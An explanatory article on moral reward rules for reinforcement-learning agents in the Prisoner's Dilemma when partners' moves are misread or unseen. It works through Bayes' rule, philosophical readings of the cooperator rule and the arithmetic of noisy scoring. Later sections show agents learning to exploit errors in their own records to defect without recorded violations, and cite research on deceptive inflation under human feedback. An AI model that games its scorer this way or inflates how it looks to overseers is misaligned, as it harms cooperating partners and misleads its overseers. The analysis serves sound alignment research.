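# Moral reward rules that depend on other agents' actions, when those actions are only partly visible

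## Moral rules as rewards, and what an agent may fail to see

A moral reward term is the part of a learning agent's training reward that adds reward when the agent keeps a stated moral rule or subtracts it when the agent breaks one. An agent is a program that chooses actions, and these agents are usually tested in small games where two of them can help or exploit each other. Some moral rules, such as "cooperate", concern only the agent's own act. Under a conditional rule, whether an act is acceptable depends on what another agent did. One example is the cooperator rule, "Do not defect against an agent that cooperated on its last move". Applying it requires knowing what the other agent did, and outside a simulator an agent often has only a noisy or incomplete view of that.

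### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, state the aim as finding a policy, meaning a mapping from states to probabilities of actions, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Discounting means that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, for some γ between 0 and 1. One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the total future reward for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The designer's intentions affect this procedure only through the reward,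 so an agent rewarded for the wrong acts learns to do them.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The game in question has two players, who move at the same time, and two moves, cooperate (C) and defect (D). These are the payoffs per round, the agent's own first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers come from *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), who used the game to train a small language model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the order of the four payoffs makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. From highest to lowest, they are: the temptation to defect alone (4), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1), and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). A player therefore gets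 a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the partner does. With these numbers the gain is always one point, 4 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. Yet if both players reason this way, each gets 1 when they could have had 3.

When the game is repeated, a player can respond to the partner's earlier moves. The best-known strategy for doing this, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. In this game, two players get the highest joint payoff by always cooperating. If they took turns exploiting each other, each would average 2 a round.

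### Four moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned several moral theories into reward formulas for this kind of game. Write R_M and R_O for the payoffs of the moral agent M and its opponent O in the current round t, and a_M(t) and a_O(t) for their moves. The four basic rewards are:

- **Utilitarian:** R_M + R_O, the sum of the two payoffs.
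- **Deontological** (duty-based): −ξ if a_M(t) = D and a_O(t−1) = C, and 0 otherwise. This is the cooperator rule, with ξ (the Greek letter xi) as the size of the penalty.
- **Equality:** 1 − |R_M − R_O| / (R_M + R_O), which is 1 when the payoffs are equal and 0 when one player takes everything.
- **Kindness:** ξ if a_M(t) = C, and 0 otherwise.

With the payoffs above and ξ = 3, the value in the 2025 paper, the formulas give these rewards to the agent:

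| Reward | Both cooperate | Agent defects alone | Agent cooperates alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Deontological | 0 | −3 or 0 | 0 | −3 or 0 |
| Equality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kindness | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The equality reward is as high for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation, because the two players' scores are equal whether they get one point each or three. The players move simultaneously, so the cooperator rule depends on the partner's move in the previous round. The entries for defection are therefore "−3 or 0": an agent that defects receives the −3 penalty if the partner cooperated in the previous round, even if the partner is defecting now. If the partner defected in the previous round, both moves earn 0, so the rule permits retaliation but doesn't require it.

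The original 2023 experiments used different numbers (payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, with ξ = 5), and their moral agents learned from the moral reward alone. In the 2025 paper, Tennant and colleagues also tried a combined reward, the game payoff minus the penalty, which is the easiest to reason about. Defecting gains one point but loses three if it breaks the rule, so an agent that sees everything does better in that round by keeping the rule. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), by contrast, favours a vector of separate reward functions for ethical values and places the agent's own achievement in the domain of self-interest.

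Researchers write such formulas by hand because the main alternative, inferring values from human ratings of a model's outputs, leaves those values implicit and hard to inspect. Fixed rules without learning also have problems, since nobody can foresee every situation and rules may contradict each other. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) therefore argue for stating the principle explicitly and letting the agent learn how to act on it.

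Even an explicit formula can be computed only when its inputs are available. The kindness rule needs only the agent's own move, and the cooperator rule needs the partner's last move. The other two rules need both agents' payoffs. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) points out that another agent's reward is available in simulation but rarely outside it.

### How an agent can fail to see a move

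In both game experiments by Tennant and colleagues, the state is the pair of moves the players actually made in the previous round. Partial observability means that the agent sees only part of what happened, or sees it with errors. Du and colleagues define it by adding an observation function. When the environment reaches state s′ after action a, the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a), and never the state itself. With several agents, each gets its own observation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the hidden part of the state is the partner's last move, and the observation is "cooperated", "defected", or no signal at all.

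Partial visibility affects an agent's reward as well as its choice of action. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) notes that agents may receive confusing reward signals from teammates' behaviour that they did not observe. An agent under the cooperator rule might defect twice after signals that look identical to it, and lose three points one time and nothing the other.

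Three different faults can produce this situation, and people who share a flat will know all of them.

A **perception error** occurs when the partner makes the move it intended but the agent misreads it. For example, your flatmate washed up last night, but a guest left more dishes this morning, so you conclude that your flatmate did nothing.

An **execution error** occurs when the partner intends one move but makes the other. For example, the flatmate sends the rent on time but the bank rejects the transfer. The literature more often calls this an "implementation error". *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) gives the example of someone who intends to cooperate but defects for lack of resources. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) attributes such errors to interference in the environment.

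A **missing observation** leaves the agent with no signal. For example, if you were abroad when it was the flatmate's turn to clean, you didn't see whether they did. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, model this by letting observers see an act only with some probability. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, use separate parameters for missing an act and misreading it. Each bystander learns of an act with probability q, and anyone who learns of it gets it wrong with probability ε.

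The distinctions matter for the cooperator rule because it refers to moves. After a perception error, the partner has actually cooperated, so defecting against it breaks the rule. After an execution error, the partner has defected, so defecting in return does not break the rule, even if the partner meant to cooperate. One could reasonably want a rule that protects intentions, but it would be a different rule. When an observation is missing, the agent knows that it lacks information, whereas a misread signal looks the same as a correct one.

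The four payoffs are all different, so an agent that sees its own payoff can work out its partner's move. For example, if it cooperated and received 0, the partner defected. Adding noise to the signal therefore doesn't hide the partner's move if the agent still sees its exact payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Bendor in which the payoff itself is noisy, so a player may infer the wrong move from it. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment with human players in which each payoff depended only on the player's own move and the signal the player received. The payoffs were set so that they still formed a Prisoner's Dilemma on average.

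The same method works for the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. If one signal in ten is wrong, a cooperating agent receives 3.375 after a "cooperated" signal and −0.375 after a "defected" signal, while a defecting agent receives 4.375 and 0.625. Over many signals, these payoffs average 3 when both agents cooperate, 0 when the agent cooperates and the other defects, 4 when the agent defects and the other cooperates, and 1 when both defect. The agent learns nothing from its payoff that it did not already know from the signal.

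It also matters who else sees the signal. Observation is public when everyone gets the same signals, right or wrong, as with a chore chart on the fridge that has the wrong box ticked. It is private when each agent sees only its own signals. The standard example of private observation, which Aoyagi and colleagues take from the economist George Stigler, is secret price cutting. Firms agree to keep prices high, but each has only its own imperfect information about what the others charge.

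In the public treatment both players saw both signals, and in the private treatment each player saw only the signal about the other. Suppose you cooperate but the signal about you wrongly shows "defected", and your partner defects in retaliation. You can see why in the public treatment, but in the private treatment the retaliation looks unprovoked.

### How much one observed defection proves

Suppose now that the agent sees a defection. How likely is it that the partner in fact cooperated?

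Let p be the prior, the probability before looking that the partner cooperated. Let ε be the error rate, here the probability of misreading a move, and assume that it is the same in both directions, as in the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, where it was 0.1. An observed defection can come about in two ways. Either the partner cooperated and the agent misread the move, with probability pε, or the partner defected and the agent read the move correctly, with probability (1−p)(1−ε). The belief b, the probability after looking that the partner cooperated, is the share of the first case in the total. This is Bayes' rule:

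b = pε / (pε + (1−p)(1−ε))

If a partner cooperates nine times in ten (p = 0.9) and the agent misreads one action in ten (ε = 0.1), then in 1,000 rounds the partner cooperates 900 times, and the agent misreads 90 of these as defections. The partner defects 100 times, and the agent reads 90 of these correctly. Half of the 180 observed defections are therefore false, so b = 0.5, even though the agent reads 90% of actions correctly.

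The same signal is much more informative when the partner cooperates only half the time. Of 500 cooperative moves, the agent misreads 50 as defections, and of 500 defections, it reads 450 correctly. One observed defection in ten is false, so b = 0.1. With a partner that cooperates 99 times in 100, b is about 0.92, and an observed defection is very likely a misreading.

An observed defection divides the odds that the partner cooperated by (1−ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1. A prior of 0.9 means odds of nine to one, so one observed defection makes them even. If a second sensor with independent errors also reports a defection on the same move, the odds fall to one to nine and b to 0.1. A second report from the same faulty camera might add nothing. A defection observed in the next round concerns a new move, so it isn't a second reading of this one, though a run of such observations is a good reason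 to revise p.

Observed cooperation from a usually cooperative partner is far more reliable than observed defection. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it raises the belief that the partner cooperated to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, which is close to conclusive. Observed defection from such a partner is close to useless as evidence, and this is a problem because the cooperator rule would excuse the agent's own defection on the basis of that signal.

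The formula needs changing when the two kinds of error occur at different rates. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* treats misreading defection as cooperation separately from misreading cooperation as defection. If the agent only misreads defection as cooperation, every defection it sees is real and b is 0. If it only misreads cooperation as defection, at a rate of 0.1, then b is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.1), or about 0.47 for the usual cooperator, which is close to the symmetric case. The rate at which the agent misreads cooperation as defection is the one to measure first, because those errors make an observed defection weaker evidence of a real one.

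With execution errors, the same arithmetic gives the probability that a defection was unintended. If the agent sees moves perfectly, and its partner means to cooperate 90% of the time but makes the move it didn't intend one time in ten, then a defection was unintended with probability 0.5. The agent's belief that the partner did cooperate is 0, because it saw the defection.

When the observation is missing, b stays at p if the agent is as likely to miss a cooperative move as a defection, as in the model of Hilbe and colleagues. If partners prefer to defect out of sight, seeing nothing is some evidence of defection. For example, if the agent sees 90% of cooperative moves but only half of the defections, then for a partner with p = 0.9, seeing nothing lowers b to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.05), or about 0.64.

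All of this assumes that p is known. A designer can estimate ε by comparing signals with moves in a simulator or in a test with known answers. The prior p is harder to estimate because it depends on the partner's policy, which changes during training if the partner is also learning. If p has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5 but the agent keeps using 0.9, it will set b to 0.5 after an observed defection instead of the correct 0.1.

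## Stating what the rule refers to: the fact, the evidence or the belief

Under the rule "do not defect against an agent that cooperated", the penalty could depend on the move the partner really made, the probability that the partner cooperated, or the agent's own belief about whether it did. Bayes' rule gives the probability but doesn't determine which of the three to use. If the designer doesn't specify one, the programmer will choose, probably by using whichever variable is most convenient.

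### What each rule needs to know

It helps to first write the rule as a condition, in the form "if X is true, add or subtract this amount." Everything in the condition is an input that someone has to supply. The table lists the inputs for six rules in their simplest two-player form. Reciprocity here means tit for tat, with a penalty for any departure from it.

| Rule | What earns the reward or penalty | Needed about the agent | Needed about the partner | When the last input exists |
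|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator rule | Penalty for defecting after the partner cooperated | Current move | Previous move | When the agent moves |
| Reciprocity | Penalty for not copying the partner's previous move | Current move | Previous move | When the agent moves |
| Punishing defectors | Bonus for defecting after the partner defected | Current move | Previous move, and perhaps what provoked it | When the agent moves |
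| Equality | More reward the closer the payoffs | Current payoff | Current payoff | After both have moved |
| Total welfare | Sum of the payoffs | Current payoff | Current payoff | After both have moved |
| Unconditional kindness | Bonus for cooperating | Current move | Nothing | When the agent moves |

The cooperator rule and reciprocity have the same inputs, but the cooperator rule uses the partner's move only when the agent defects. An agent that always cooperates therefore keeps the rule without knowing its partner's moves. For example, the model that Tennant and colleagues trained on total welfare cooperated almost regardless of its opponent's last move, and it followed the cooperator rule as well as the model they trained on that rule. Information about the partner starts to matter when the agent has a reason to defect, as it does under the combined reward. Reciprocity also treats cooperating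 with a defector as an error, so neither move is safe without that information.

Judging punishment can require a longer history. The partner's defection may have been retaliation, and checking this requires knowing the agent's own move in the round before it. With more than two players, it may be necessary to know what a third agent did.

The rules also differ in when an agent can know its score. An agent that has seen its partner's last move can work out how the cooperator rule will score each of its options before it chooses. Under total welfare, it can't know its score until both agents have moved, even if it sees every move accurately, because the score depends on the move its partner is making at the same time.

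### The last move or the payoff

Tennant and colleagues conclude that the cooperator rule is easier to implement than a utilitarian reward when an agent has only its own observations. A utilitarian reward needs both players' payoffs, or a reliable estimate of them, whereas the cooperator rule "only requires a memory of one previous move of an opponent".

That is right in some settings. For example, a delivery robot that meets another robot at a narrow doorway can detect whether the other gave way, but not how the delay affected that robot's owner.

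In other settings, moves are hidden and results are public. Suppose some fishing boats agree to stay out of a closed area, and the harbour weighs and publishes every catch. Anyone can add up this season's catches, but it is much harder to know whether a particular boat stayed out, since nobody on shore saw it and a big catch might be luck. The total welfare rule is easier to compute here, because the cooperator rule lacks its main input. An agent can only remember moves it observed, and if it misreads one in ten, it will still have those errors even with a perfect memory.

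The advantage nearly disappears in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoff table is fixed, so anyone who knows both moves can look up both payoffs, and an agent can infer both moves from its own payoff. The two rules therefore need the same kind of information, one about the current round and the other about the previous round. The 2025 experiment couldn't test the claim about observability, because the prompt gave the model the payoff table, both players' previous moves and both players' points. A test would need prompts that sometimes misstate or omit the opponent's move.

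Someone also has to decide what counts as cooperating. In a matrix game the moves are labelled, here with the neutral words "action1" and "action2". When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two labels after training, the model's behaviour changed, and they concluded that it couldn't reason about the labels in reverse. Outside a game, actions have no labels, so an agent with a perfect view of the doorway could still misjudge whether the other robot was giving way or had stalled.

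### Four readings of one rule

Suppose that in one round the partner means to defect but cooperates by mistake. The agent's sensor, which is wrong one time in ten, shows a defection. This partner has recently cooperated only half the time, so the evidence gives a probability of 0.1 that it cooperated. But the agent is still using a prior of 0.99 from an earlier period, so it believes with probability 0.92 that the partner cooperated, and it defects anyway. Whether the agent broke the rule depends on whether the rule refers to what the partner did, what the evidence supports or what the agent believes.

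| Reading | The partner counts as a cooperator if | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Act | it made the cooperative move | Broken |
| Intention | it meant to make the cooperative move | Kept |
| Evidence | the signals, prior and error rate make cooperation probable | Kept |
| Belief | the agent thinks cooperation probable | Broken |

The partner's act and its intention are both matters of fact. Moral philosophers have argued for decades over whether duties depend on facts, evidence or beliefs. Much of the argument goes back to an example in Jackson (1991), *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which.

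Going by the facts, Jill ought to prescribe the cure, but given what she knows, she ought to prescribe drug A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns a value of 100 to a cure, 90 to relief and −100 to death. B and C then each have an expected value of 0, and A has 90, so Jill should choose A even though it is certain not to be the best drug. "Do whatever is most likely to be right" is therefore bad advice, since it ignores how bad each mistake would be. An agent that defects whenever its partner more probably defected than not makes the same error, because it loses three points for a breach and gains only one for the defection.

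Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* defines three senses of "wrong", which are quoted in *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if our beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. Parfit thought we should use all three senses.

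Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, disagrees with Parfit. In his version of the case, drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence favours C. If an adviser tells her that she objectively ought to give A, subjectively B and prospectively C, she will reply that she has to give the patient one drug and wants to know which. A programmer faces the same problem, because the code must either subtract the penalty or not. It could subtract several smaller penalties, one for each reading, but then someone has to choose the weights. Parfit's approach suits testing, where a designer can count breaches under every reading and compare the totals.

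In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman's own answer is that the rule should refer to the evidence. His rough first formulation, that one ought to do what is "probably the best option", can't be right as it stands, because Jackson's Jill should choose a drug that certainly isn't the best. Elsewhere in the book, he writes instead that an agent ought to choose the option that is morally most reasonable for them to choose. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this a first approximation too, since the view gets more complex as the book goes on.

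A rule based on evidence needs to specify which evidence counts. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes the evidence available, the evidence available to the agent, and what we know even if the agent doesn't. For a robot, these could be everything the building's cameras recorded, what its own camera recorded, and what its operator found out afterwards. The article also casts doubt on whether one can say what someone ought to do "given only" a single fact. For example, whether a promise binds depends on whether the person made it freely. A rule that applies "given only that the sensor showed a defection" has the same problem, because how strongly the signal indicates a real defection depends on how often the partner cooperates.

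### The case for each reading

A designer who wants to protect cooperators should make the rule refer to what the partner actually did. A cooperating partner is no better off when the agent defects by honest mistake than when it defects deliberately. The agent also has a reason to look carefully, since a misreading brings the same penalty as a deliberate breach, and it can't change what its partner did by changing its own belief. The usual objection is that the penalty then depends partly on luck. Zimmerman describes a case in which Jill throws a cloth over the drugs and picks one at random, which is unreasonable even if she happens to pick the best one. Similarly, an agent that defects without looking escapes the penalty if its partner happened to have defected. This seems to me a stronger objection to judging single acts than to training a policy.

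 Over thousands of rounds the luck averages out, and an agent that never looks will pay for it.

Intention is the better choice if the aim is to sustain cooperation between agents that intend to cooperate. For example, a flatmate who sent the rent is still a good flatmate if the bank rejects the payment. Ordinary moral judgements often make this kind of distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one view on which you may kill a wrongful aggressor in self-defence but not an "innocent threat", someone who endangers you through no fault of their own. The drawback is that an agent can see its partner's moves perfectly and still be unsure what the partner intended. A simulator can store the intended move before adding the error, but a learning partner's "intention" is only the move that its policy selected.

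Under an evidence-based rule, an agent is responsible only for what it could have known. Carelessness doesn't excuse it, because the standard is the belief that the signals support, whatever the agent actually believed. Auditors with the same signals, prior and error rate will also reach the same verdict. But someone has to supply the prior and the error rate, and the rule doesn't protect a cooperator in rounds where the evidence wrongly points to defection.

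The best argument for basing the rule on belief is that acting on a belief shows the agent's character, even when the belief is false. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of someone who takes a baby's candy and throws it in the dirt for fun, not knowing that it contains poison. The act is selfish even though it leaves the baby better off. Likewise, an agent that defects while convinced that its partner cooperated is willing to exploit cooperators, even if the partner actually defected. A belief-based penalty also requires no information from outside the agent. But training changes the agent's beliefs as well as its actions, so the agent may come to believe whatever lets it avoid the penalty.

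### Absolute rules and small risks

A penalty of three points is finite, so a large enough gain could outweigh it. Some moral rules are supposed to be absolute, and it is hard to say what an absolute rule requires of someone who isn't sure whether it applies. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three answers: the rule forbids an act if there is any chance the act breaks it, only if the act is certain to break it, or only if the chance exceeds some threshold.

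With a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, the belief b never reaches 0 or 1 unless it started there. If the rule applies whenever there is any chance that the other agent cooperated, the agent is never allowed to defect, and the cooperator rule becomes unconditional cooperation. If the rule requires certainty, it never applies. The remaining option is to apply the rule when b passes a threshold, and the obvious objection is that any particular number looks arbitrary.

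Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018), derives a probability threshold for acting on a possible duty. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, but you also have a ticket to a big game. The game is worth 20 to you and painting 5, but keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. Let q be the probability that you promised. Painting rules out the worst outcome and is the only way to reach the best. The game can do better only on the chance of getting at least 20, which is 1 − q for the game and q for painting. Once q reaches 0.5, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Tarsney argues that you then ought not to go to the game.

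Applying this to the cooperator rule, under which the agent has a duty to cooperate whenever the partner cooperated, gives a threshold of b = 0.5. When p is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, an observed defection supports a belief of exactly 0.5, so the agent would have to cooperate.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) presents the best-known objection to thresholds. Two skiers on separate slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You may kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and either skier might be unaware of the danger, and so innocent. The chance of innocence is just below the threshold for each skier, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it. So each shooting is permitted on its own, but shooting both is not.

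This happens often in a repeated game. If b is 0.1 each time the agent defects, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 19% after two defections and 65% after ten.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends the threshold by basing the rule on what each individual is entitled to object to. On this view, you may shoot both skiers, because neither faces too high a risk of being wronged. That would help an agent that meets a new partner every round, but not one that keeps the same partner, since, as Huemer points out, the risks to one person can add up in the same way. Suppose the agent may run a total risk of up to 50% that it wrongs a given partner. At b = 0.1 it could defect six times but not a seventh, even though the evidence against the partner was just as strong the seventh time.

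A finite penalty avoids this puzzle because expected penalties add up. It can keep much of the absolute rule's force if it is larger than any possible gain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. For example, if saving lives can never be worth more than 100 and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, no number of lives justifies killing an innocent person for certain, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%. The cooperator rule with ξ = 3 works like this within a single round. Defecting gains one point, so it is never worthwhile when it is known to breach the rule, but it is worthwhile when the chance of a breach is below one third.

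Tarsney thinks that weighing expected values gives up most of what was distinctive about duty-based ethics. But a designer who makes the rule a reward has little choice, because Q-learning averages rewards and can't learn usefully from a reward of minus infinity. The alternative is to take the rule out of the reward. Tennant and colleagues describe a "normative supervisor", a separate program that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. For the cooperator rule, the supervisor would still have to determine the partner's last move, so the threshold problem would return.

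### Who computes the reward

According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, the environment produces the reward in the classic setup. Tennant and colleagues instead show the moral agent calculating its own reward. The two arrangements give the same reward when every move is visible, but they can amount to different rules when some moves are hidden or misread.

A true violation is a breach according to what happened, and a recorded violation is a breach according to the agent's stored observations, or record. Suppose the partner cooperates, but the agent misreads this as a defection and defects. A simulator with access to the real move subtracts three points, while a program that uses the agent's record subtracts nothing. If the agent instead misreads a defection as cooperation and defects, the simulator subtracts nothing and the program subtracts three points.

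| Reading | Where a simulator gets the verdict | Where a deployed system gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The partner's real move | Nowhere, unless someone checks later |
| Intention | The move the partner chose, before any error | Nowhere, or from the partner's own account |
| Evidence | The signal, prior and error rate | The same, if the prior and error rate still hold |
| Belief | The agent's own estimate | The same |

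A rule that uses the raw record doesn't match any of these readings, because it counts a "defected" signal as proof of defection even when the evidence puts the chance of defection at only 50%.

Training on the simulator's truth lets the agent learn how far to trust its signals, because it acts on what it sees but is rewarded according to what actually happened. A fact-based reward can in this way teach evidence-based conduct. Once training stops, the agent no longer needs a reward, so it doesn't matter that nobody outside the simulator can compute one. But the simulator needs realistic partners and error rates. Tennant and colleagues warn that an agent may behave badly after deployment if its simulated environment misrepresented the real one.

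A problem arises if the agent keeps learning after deployment, which Tennant and colleagues count among the advantages of learning agents. The penalty formula uses the partner's real last move, which the deployed system doesn't have. A developer might substitute the observed move. The code would still run with the same ξ, but the penalty would then apply to recorded violations rather than real ones. With the usual cooperator, the agent misreads 90 cooperative moves as defections in every 1,000 rounds, and defecting after any of them would no longer be penalised. An agent that had learned in the simulator to distrust observed defections would now learn to exploit them.

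A designer can avoid this by freezing the policy at deployment, or by using an evidence-based penalty from the start and keeping its prior and error rate up to date. Another option is to have people check what the partner did in a random sample of rounds, and to let the agent learn only from those rounds.

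## Working out what the rule against harming cooperators rewards under noise

What an agent learns from the cooperator rule depends on what it sees when it moves and on the information used to compute its reward. The program that computes the reward, called the scorer, may use the true moves, the agent's own record or a separate record. Once the payoffs and the penalty are fixed, simple arithmetic shows what the agent will learn in each case.

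Suppose the agent receives the combined reward, which is its game payoff minus a penalty of ξ = 3 for each breach. Defecting always gains one point in the current round, so it raises the expected combined reward for that round when the expected penalty is below 1.

This calculation counts only the current round. That is accurate if the partner's later moves don't depend on what the agent does, as with a partner that cooperates nine times in ten regardless. It is wrong for a partner that plays tit for tat, which responds to a defection by defecting in the next round. The agent then loses three points in that round whichever move it makes (0 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 4). With a discount factor above 1/3, the agent would do better to cooperate even without a moral reward. The calculations below assume a partner that doesn't retaliate, so only the moral reward can deter the agent from defecting.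 They also assume that the agent chooses its move from the signal alone and can't use its payoffs to work out what the partner did.

### The scorer knows the truth

During training in a simulator, the scorer can use the partner's real move while the agent sees only a signal that is wrong one time in ten. If b is the probability that the partner cooperated, the expected penalty for defecting is 3b, so defecting has a higher expected reward than cooperating when b is below 1/3.

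The table shows the average reward for each move.

| Partner cooperates | Signal | b | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | "defected" | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 − 1.5 = 2.2 |
| 90% of the time | "cooperated" | 0.99 | 2.7 | 3.7 − 3.0 = 0.7 |
| 50% of the time | "defected" | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 − 0.3 = 2.2 |
| 50% of the time | "cooperated" | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 − 2.7 = −0.2 |

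The agent learns to cooperate with a partner that usually cooperates, even after it sees a defection, but it learns to defect after the same signal when the partner cooperates half the time. It doesn't need to know Bayes' rule for this, because the average rewards already reflect how often the signal is wrong.

The switch comes at p = 9/11, or about 0.82. A partner that cooperates 83% of the time is never wronged, because the agent ignores the defections it sees. If that rate falls to just 80%, the agent defects after every observed defection, and in 8% of rounds it commits a true violation by defecting after a cooperative move. If the partner is learning too, p could cross this threshold several times during training.

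The agent defects only when b is below 1/ξ, so a larger penalty ξ lowers the threshold for defection. For the agent to keep cooperating after it sees the partner with p = 0.5 defect, ξ would have to exceed 10. The agent would then never respond to that partner's defections, although nine in ten of the defections it sees are real.

If the agent receives only the moral term and no game payoff, it never gains anything by defecting, so any chance of a breach is enough to make it cooperate. Under noise it therefore cooperates unconditionally, as it would under an absolute rule against risking a breach.

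*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that depend on past events when the detector of those events makes mistakes. It uses reward machines, small state machines that track what has happened so far. For the cooperator rule, the machine would have to store only whether the partner's last move was cooperative. The agent keeps a Bayesian belief about which events really occurred, and learns the machine itself from the noisy record. It did about as well as agents given a hand-written machine, and better than a recurrent neural network that processed the history without a reward machine. That is some reason to calculate b explicitly and give it to the agent. But the example task is fetching coffee and taking it to an office, which involves no partner whose changing habits would change p.

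### The scorer uses the agent's own record

Now suppose the scorer sees the same signal as the agent. After a "defected" signal, the recorded rule allows defection, so defecting gains the agent one point with no penalty. After a "cooperated" signal, defecting would gain it one point but lose it three. The agent therefore learns to defect after every "defected" signal and to cooperate otherwise, whatever the value of p.

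The agent's record then contains no violations. But with the usual cooperator, half of the defections the agent sees are misreadings, so half of its own defections are against a partner that cooperated. The agent actually violates the rule in 9% of rounds.

That share grows as the partner cooperates more often. If the partner cooperates 99 times in 100, about 92% of the agent's defections are breaches. Raising the penalty ξ, even from 3 to 1,000, doesn't help when the scorer never applies it.

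A similar gap can arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare a model's outputs and their preferences become the reward. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), if people judge from partial observations, training favours behaviour that looks good to them, even over behaviour that is better. One possible result is "deceptive inflation", in which a policy scores better on what people can observe and leads them to overestimate it more. The agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't need to mislead anyone, because random errors in its record are enough to excuse its defections.

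In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe the general problem, in which sensor errors or software bugs make the observed reward differ from the true one. They found that standard learning methods did badly even when adjusted to compensate for the corruption. When the sensor errors were systematic, richer data sometimes solved the problem completely.

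For the cooperator rule, a second sensor might be enough to prevent violations, even if it is no more accurate than the first. Suppose the scorer has its own sensor, also wrong one time in ten, with errors independent of the agent's. When the agent's sensor shows the usual cooperator defecting, the partner has a 50% chance of having cooperated, and the scorer's sensor has a 50% chance of showing cooperation. Defecting then has an expected penalty of 1.5, so the agent cooperates, and true violations fall from 9% of rounds to zero. The violations occurred because the agent and the scorer shared the same errors, so a designer who can afford only cheap sensors should at least give them separate ones.

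### Nobody saw the move

Suppose next that the agent gets no signal in 30% of rounds, whatever the partner did. In the other 70%, the signal is still wrong one time in ten. The scorer uses the agent's record, so it now needs a default value for rounds with no signal.

A programmer can easily choose a default for unseen moves by accident. If the code subtracts three points when the agent defects and the partner's recorded move equals "cooperated", the agent gets no penalty for defecting when the entry is empty. It then learns to defect whenever it can't see its partner's move.

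With the usual cooperator, 270 of the 300 unseen moves in every 1,000 rounds are cooperative, and the agent defects after all of them. In the other 700 rounds, it misreads 63 cooperative moves and defects after those too. It therefore commits 333 true violations, in about 33% of rounds, but still has no recorded ones. The agent defects 426 times in total, and in 78% of those cases the other agent had cooperated.

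Zero is the highest score the cooperator rule can give, so it is not a neutral value for missing data. Leaving the moral term at zero treats an agent that defected without seeing the other agent's action as if it had certainly kept the rule.

The opposite default is to assume that the partner cooperated. The agent then loses three points for defecting without a signal, so it cooperates whenever it can't see, and true violations drop to the 63 misreadings, about 6% of rounds. In rounds without a signal, the rule now penalizes defection whatever the partner did. With a partner that hardly ever cooperates, the agent gives up a point in each of these 300 rounds. A partner that can block the camera can also exploit the rule by defecting every time and collecting 4 points while the agent cooperates.

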